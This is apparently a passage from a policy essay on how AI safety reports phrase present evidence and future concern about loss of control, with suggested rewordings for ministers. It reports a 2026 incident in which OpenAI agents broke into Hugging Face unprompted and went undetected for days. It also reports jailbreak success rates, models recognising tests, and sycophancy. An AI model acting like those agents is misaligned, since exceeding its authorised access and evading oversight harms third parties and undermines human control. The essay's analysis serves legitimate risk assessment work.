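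A caveat such as "the evidence is insufficient" is a poor reason to ban a technology or to ignore it, but a good reason to make companies disclose what they know. A minister could reach that conclusion from the present wording, so the report does not need a more alarming sentence for this purpose. It would help, though, if the report explained whether the evidence is missing because nobody has looked, because a company has withheld it, or because the systems do not exist yet.

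### Bengio as Chair and as researcher

Another way to address the problem is for the chair of a restrained report to give stronger warnings in their own name, as Yoshua Bengio does. In principle, ministers then get both the findings that many experts can support and the judgement of someone who knows the evidence well, without mistaking one for the other.

The division is hard to maintain in practice. Free Malaysia Today's coverage of the first edition mixed Bengio's fear of extinction with the report's findings. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published the day the second edition launched, distinguished them more carefully, marking some of his remarks as those of a researcher, not the Chair. In those remarks, he said that he did not know whether researchers would learn to make AI reliably do what people intend before it becomes transformative, and that he grows more optimistic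 about international agreement as evidence of the risks builds up.

He did not label his most pointed remark as personal. He said that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", and Transformer used a version of this as its headline. The report makes no recommendations, but a minister who saw the headline would reasonably think that its Chair had made one. In this interview, the remarks he labelled as personal were the more tentative ones, although a reader might expect him to be more cautious when speaking as Chair.

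The arrangement also gives Bengio's judgement extra weight. Narayanan advised on the same edition and publishes much less alarming views under his own name, but he does not present the report to governments. A minister who looks for the opinion behind the cautious text will usually find Bengio's, and may assume all the authors privately share it. Anyone who already distrusts warnings about AI can instead discount the report because Bengio chairs it.

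Letting Bengio speak freely is still better than silencing him or writing his views into the report. Ministers learn from his personal warnings that a leading researcher who has seen the evidence is worried, but not how many of his co-authors agree, which they would need to know to settle on a value of p.

### Who acts in a sentence about AI

Eryk Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, believes that Bengio's advocacy has already influenced the UN panel's July 2026 report. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects to the report's definition of AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", and the EU's 2024 AI Act describes AI systems as designed by someone. The UN definition mentions neither designers nor objectives.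 Salvaggio argues that the report's focus on powerful machines comes from Bengio's concern with existential risk, and that warnings about that risk work as free advertising for the companies that sell the machines.

His own comparison weakens the claim about Bengio. The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, well before the UN panel existed, so at least part of the change has another cause. He also gives no evidence that warnings increase sales. A definition of AI does not have to mention its makers, any more than a definition of a bridge has to mention engineers.

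The objection is stronger against sentences about causes. The panel wrote that AI chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users. Salvaggio replies that companies trained the chatbots on human ratings, which strengthened the habit, and that executives then chose to release them. He points out that the panel makes the same argument elsewhere in its report, tracing harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. Tucker and colleagues later made a similar complaint about the panel's brief on the OpenAI incident.

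This kind of wording affects r in the decision rule. A minister who reads that chatbots developed a bad habit may see little that a government could prevent, while one who reads that companies rewarded flattering answers can see what to regulate. A stronger warning worded like the first might therefore achieve nothing. If "AI may escape human control" doubled a minister's estimate of p from 10% to 20%, but also made the danger seem like a force of nature and halved r from 0.2 to 0.1, p × L × r would be unchanged.

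Salvaggio's model for better wording is the IPCC, which stays neutral while stating plainly that human activity causes global warming. Sentences about AI need slightly more care, because developers do not intend everything their systems do. Writing only that OpenAI attacked Hugging Face would suggest that someone at OpenAI ordered the attack. A minister would learn more from a sentence saying that OpenAI trained and tested agents that broke into another company without being told to, and that OpenAI did not notice for days.

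## Ways to state present evidence and future concern together

Writers can tell ministers more about future AI systems without making a finding sound more alarming. They can add a number, a date, a trend, a rating of the evidence or a count of those who disagree. Several assessments already do some of this. Researchers have closely tested how readers respond to only one of these additions, a number beside a likelihood word. The case for the others rests on logic and experience in other fields.

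### Numbers and confidence ratings

The easiest addition is a number or range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". In the experiments by Budescu and colleagues, this brought readers closer to the intended meaning, while a scale printed elsewhere helped much less.

The Bletchley writers already give numbers for what researchers can count. In the Second Key Update, a short November 2025 supplement to the first edition, Bengio reports that sophisticated attackers can get past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The number of attempts matters as much as the percentage. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be just under 7%, because 1 − 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. Writers could then truthfully state either that safeguards stop 93% of attempts or that attackers succeed half the time, and ministers would get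 very different impressions of the same models.

Nobody can count future losses of control, so putting a number on their likelihood risks false precision. Suppose again that five experts put the likelihood at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The median is 10%, but if one expert had been absent, it would have been between 7.5% and 20%, depending on which one. A range is less misleading, though the narrowest one that includes all five estimates runs from 1% to 60%.

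A confidence rating addresses readers' tendency to confuse the quality of the evidence with the likelihood of the outcome. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two into a level of confidence and give a likelihood only where the evidence can support one. Where scientists understand the processes too poorly for either, authors are expected to explain which factors govern the outcome and which indicators to watch.

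Under this system, the statement "AI systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for loss of control" might rate medium evidence and high agreement. The forecasts "AI systems will have those capabilities by 2030" and "AI systems will not have those capabilities by 2030" would probably both rate limited evidence and low agreement. A minister who saw all three ratings would notice that the reassuring forecast has no better support than the alarming one.

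The IPCC has used its ratings to deal with a problem in its 2007 report, which left faster ice flow out of its table of sea-level projections. Its 2021 assessment of the physical science projected a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. The summary added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists understand ice sheets so poorly.

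Writers can also give a high confidence rating to a statement that is too vague to be wrong, a practice that an independent review of the IPCC criticised in 2010. For example, "AI systems are improving in relevant areas" would deserve high confidence, but a minister could not learn from the rating how fast they are improving.

### Asking experts for probabilities

When researchers have neither measurements nor a tested theory, they can ask experts for probabilities in a structured way. The organisers define the outcome precisely enough that anyone can tell later whether it happened. They recruit experts with different views and ask each one privately for a low, a middle and a high estimate. The experts then read one another's reasons and revise their answers, and the organisers publish the spread of estimates as well as the middle one. Some organisers give more weight to experts who did well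 on questions with known answers. One basis for the IPCC's 2-metre figure for sea-level rise was an exercise like this with ice-sheet specialists.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites economists' forecasts in a footnote to its July report. Their median forecast for 2030 was that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, would grow by 1.2% a year. When they assumed rapid AI progress, their median rose to between 1.9% and 2.0%. The panel adds that the vast majority of the disagreement was among growth forecasts that assumed the same speed of AI progress.

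The panel concludes from this that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, "not whether AI advances". That goes slightly too far. Economists could disagree strongly about whether AI will advance rapidly, and it would barely show in their growth forecasts, because the medians are less than one percentage point apart. But the result deserves a better place than a footnote, because a finance minister can learn from it that waiting to see how fast AI improves would not settle how it affects growth.

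Forecasts for each scenario would also help with loss of control. Suppose, using invented figures, that experts put the probability of loss of control by 2030 at 10% if AI progress is very fast and at 1% otherwise. In the pilot study that the second edition cites, AI forecasting experts gave a burst of rapid progress a 20% chance, which would make the overall probability 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. With the superforecasters' 8%, it would be 1.7%. A minister who knew only the 2.8% would not know to raise it to 10% once very fast progress arrived.

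Such exercises take time, and they fail if the question is vague. The OpenAI incident arguably meets the UN panel's definition of loss of control but not the Bletchley one, so experts using different definitions would be answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that no estimate of extinction risk is reliable enough to guide policy, however carefully the organisers collect it. Their objection is weaker for narrow questions with near dates, such as whether an AI agent will copy itself to an outside computer and keep running there by the end of 2027. Forecasts on such questions can be checked against what happens, and after enough of them readers will know whose to trust.

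### Trends, cut-offs and review dates

A minister could judge how long to rely on a finding about current systems if it came with the evidence cut-off, the speed of change and the date of the next review. The Bletchley report gives its cut-off and the main trend, but many pages away from the sentence about loss of control.

The UN panel states a trend and its consequence together in its executive summary. It gives a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks, then writes that agents "will soon complete" tasks that take programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". Without that condition, the words "will soon complete", which UN News used at the launch, would give readers a forecast that the panel did not make.

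The panel could also have replaced "soon" with dates. In May 2026 the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was about three hours. Reaching a 40-hour working week would take 3.7 more doublings, or about 15 months at the faster speed and 26 months at the slower one. "Soon" would then mean between August 2027 and July 2028, if the trend lasts and the 80% horizon grows as fast as the one the panel cites.

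A trend can mislead if writers choose the wrong measure. In the same report, the panel gives scores on CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known software flaws. The score was 22.6% a year earlier, 66.6% for the previous generation of systems and 83.1% for the preview models of 2026. The gain fell from 44 points to 16.5, which looks like a slowdown, but the share of tasks failed roughly halved each time, from 77.4% to 33.4% and then to 16.9%. Gains in points have to shrink as scores approach 100%, even if the systems keep improving just as quickly.

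The two Key Updates of 2025 were meant to keep the International AI Safety Report current between annual editions. The first covered mathematical reasoning, programming and autonomous operation, along with biological risks, hacking and the difficulty of overseeing advanced models. The second covered safeguards and risk management. It opens with a page of highlights, most of which describe both the current situation and how it is changing. For example, attackers' success rate against safeguards was falling but still high.

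Updates limit how outdated a figure can become. If a capability doubles every four months, replacing the figure that often keeps it within a factor of two of the current value. This requires more drafting and reviewing by people who mostly have other jobs. The Second Key Update is organized by type of safeguard, so a minister who remembered a sentence from the January report had to work out whether anything in the update changed it. A one-page list of the old findings, each marked as unchanged, revised or withdrawn, would have made this clear.

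The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has promised something similar. It describes its July report as a snapshot that "requires a commitment to revision". On the web page for its September brief, the panel says it will post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones below. So far it has posted only the first, an "advance unedited version" dated 21 September. Keeping the old versions lets readers see whether the panel has strengthened or dropped a finding.

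Review dates can become a political problem. UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock* reports that an IPCC session in Addis Ababa ended without agreement on when to publish the next three volumes. Since early 2024, governments have argued about whether all three should appear before they take stock of climate action at the end of 2028. About a dozen developing countries and Russia want a later date, which they say would allow more time for research from poorer countries. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors replied in an open letter that an assessment cannot serve its purpose if it is published after the decisions it is meant to inform. The UN's AI panel is freer because its findings do not need approval from governments or the UN.

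### Conditions that would change a finding

Writers can also state in advance which observation would lead them to change a finding, and how. For example, they might write that if an agent copied itself to outside computers and kept running there, they would no longer hold that AI systems lack the capabilities for loss of control.

AI companies already make conditional statements of this kind. By November 2025, at least 12 had published what Bengio calls Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. In these documents, a company describes the tests it plans to run and the protections it plans to add as its models become more capable. A consensus report may not be allowed to recommend protections, but it can state the conditions under which its own finding would change.

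Governments may soon want such statements. On the day the UN brief came out, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. The news agency dpa-AFX reports in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* (2026) that Secretary-General Guterres highlighted their call to explore an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Somebody would have to define those thresholds beforehand, and a panel of scientists is better placed to do it than diplomats during a crisis.

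A vague condition, such as the first edition's exception for "extremely rapid" progress, is little use. But if the threshold is precise, a company might avoid running the test that would show it had been crossed, and readers might assume that everything below it is safe.

It would help to choose some events that the developer cannot hide. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in of July 2026 five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. According to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), 400 scientists from 34 countries have called for a body to register and publish serious AI safety incidents. With such a register, report writers could check their conditions without relying on what companies choose to disclose.

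### Reporting who disagrees

In the executive summary of the 2024 interim report, the contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The contents page lists a "Differing views" section on page 86, between the Chair's note and the glossary. A minister who read only the summary would learn that the experts disagreed but would not see any dissenter's own words.

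The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI handles dissent in its disclaimer, where members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the July report ("unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous"). This wording lets members sign without giving up their objections, but readers can't tell whether a member objects to the finding on loss of control or the one on electricity use. With only 40 members, the panel could print a count beside each main finding, such as "34 of 40 agree".

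e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes a fuller account of disagreement from the first edition. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. This is better than "experts disagree", because a reader learns that there are at least three camps and why the middle one is worried. But "some" could be three people or sixty. A distribution would give the size of each camp.

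A distribution of opinions means little unless readers know who was in the group. Hinton and Bengio signed the letter from the 400 scientists, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not. Support is therefore unanimous among the signatories and two to one among the three prizewinners. Neither figure measures expert opinion, since people sign letters they already agree with. For a poll to be informative, its organisers have to choose the group before they know its answers and report how many people declined.

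Naming a dissenter can give decision-makers an explanation they can check, which a percentage would not. According to Infostart, LeCun thinks the recent incidents point mainly to engineering mistakes and not to an existential risk from AI. A minister can test that explanation by asking whether the incidents stop once companies fix their engineering. But a famous name can make one person's view look like that of half the field, and experts may be less frank when employers and governments can see what they said. An anonymous poll with a few signed explanations would largely avoid both problems.

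### How the UN panel separates evidence from trajectories

According to the press release, the brief on the OpenAI incident by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "separates what the 2026 incident shows from possible future trajectories" and examines how the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm in more capable agents.

Common Dreams quotes an explanation that links present evidence to future concern. Making an AI system more competent usually helps when its mistakes come from a lack of knowledge, but when its actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, better planning "can instead strengthen the unwanted behavior". The panel can therefore explain why an incident in 2026 is relevant to the systems of 2028 without forecasting what those systems will do. A minister can question the explanation, for instance by asking how anyone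 knows that the agents had a consistent goal.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats uncertainty about its likelihood as evidence of controllability. On the brief's web page, the panel adds that stopping the agents "does not demonstrate that humans will retain control over more capable agents". These statements address the misreading central to the complaint about caveats better than anything in the Bletchley summaries. But a minister still does not learn whether the chance of losing control is one in ten or one in a thousand, or what would help to decide. Readers can also repeat one half of such a statement without the other, as happened with Southwood's warning about BSE.

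The panel was less careful in the rest of the press release. It treated neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default explanation and training that gives agents goals of their own as the graver concern. It then concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", without giving a date, likelihood or confidence rating. This presented a possible trajectory as already under way, and it was the part that spread. Common Dreams put "unravelling" in its headline, and dpa-AFX used the word in the first sentence of its report.

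The critics have mostly disputed what the incident shows. Tucker and colleagues argue that agents write messages that are plausible given their training data and the text before them, so investigators should not infer motives from those messages. In their view, the developers gave the system a fixed goal and removed the legitimate ways to reach it, so it did what they had built it to do. If this view is right, the case for a hidden goal is weaker, and so is the argument that better planning will make matters worse. The break-in happened regardless of how anyone interprets the messages.

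This dispute suggests that separating present evidence from future concern is not enough. The panel could have described what the agents did, then given its explanation of why, then said what might follow in more capable systems. LeCun and Tucker and colleagues could accept the description and reject the explanation, and a minister would see exactly where they disagree with the panel.

### The February finding rewritten

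With most of these additions, the February 2026 finding might have read as follows. This illustrative wording uses only evidence the writers had at the time. The letters stand for the results of a poll that nobody has held.

For example, a report could say, "AI systems tested up to November 2025 were not capable of escaping human control in a way that left no clear path to regaining it. We have medium confidence in this finding because some models recognise tests. Agents could complete, half the time, software tasks that take people just over two hours. The length of these tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a trend that may not continue. We will review this finding by August 2026, or at once if an agent works outside its developer's restrictions for more than a day before anyone notices, or copies itself to outside computers and keeps running. We asked N contributors for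 the probability of loss of control by 2030. A quarter answered below A%, half below B% and three-quarters below C%, and D declined to answer."

The date in the first sentence prevents readers from taking "current" to mean the day they open the report. The confidence rating should stop them from treating the finding as proven. But a hundred authors might disagree about the rating. Some would want "high" because nearly everyone agreed about the systems of 2025, while others would want "low" because a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

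The trend is meant for the minister who would otherwise assume that AI systems will continue to lack the capabilities they lack today. Some authors would object that software tasks are a poor guide to loss of control, which also depends on whether a system is inclined to cause harm and has the opportunity. Others would say that the seven-month figure was already too slow. But the report already contained both figures, so the authors would disagree only about whether to put them next to this finding.

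The third sentence sets out when the finding expires. Its first trigger would have been met in July 2026, because OpenAI did not detect its agents' attack for days. This is weak evidence that the trigger is a good one, since it is easy to choose a good trigger after the event. Reviewers from companies might object that one careless network setting could trigger a review, and the secretariat would need staff for reviews at short notice. But a false alarm would take a few experts some days of work and would not oblige any government to act.

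Authors are most likely to refuse the fourth sentence, which would keep readers from replacing "experts disagree" with whatever number they already had in mind. Narayanan, who advised on the edition, thinks probabilities of this kind are too unreliable for policy. But signing the sentence would commit him to less than signing a joint estimate. Someone who says 1% and someone who says 60% would have to negotiate a shared figure, and the result would probably depend as much on who held out longest as on the evidence. Both can sign an accurate record of their answers, and anyone who objects to the exercise can be counted among the D who declined. A harder objection is that newspapers would print B and leave out everything else.

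The rewrite is about 130 words long, and the published sentence has 20. If the executive summary had ten 20-word findings, rewriting them all this way would turn 200 words into 1,300, and ministers already have little time to read the summary. Longer passages also give journalists and chatbots more to cut. If they kept only the first sentence of the rewrite, readers would get the reassurance without the trend, which would be worse than the sentence Bengio and colleagues published.

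A shorter version would survive cutting better: "AI systems tested up to November 2025 lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but the length of the software tasks they could do alone was doubling about every seven months." It is 11 words longer than the original and replaces "improving in relevant areas" with a rate of improvement. It requires no poll or new evidence, so few authors would have grounds to refuse it. The confidence rating, the triggers and the poll could go in the chapter, where authors who object to them would have room to explain why.
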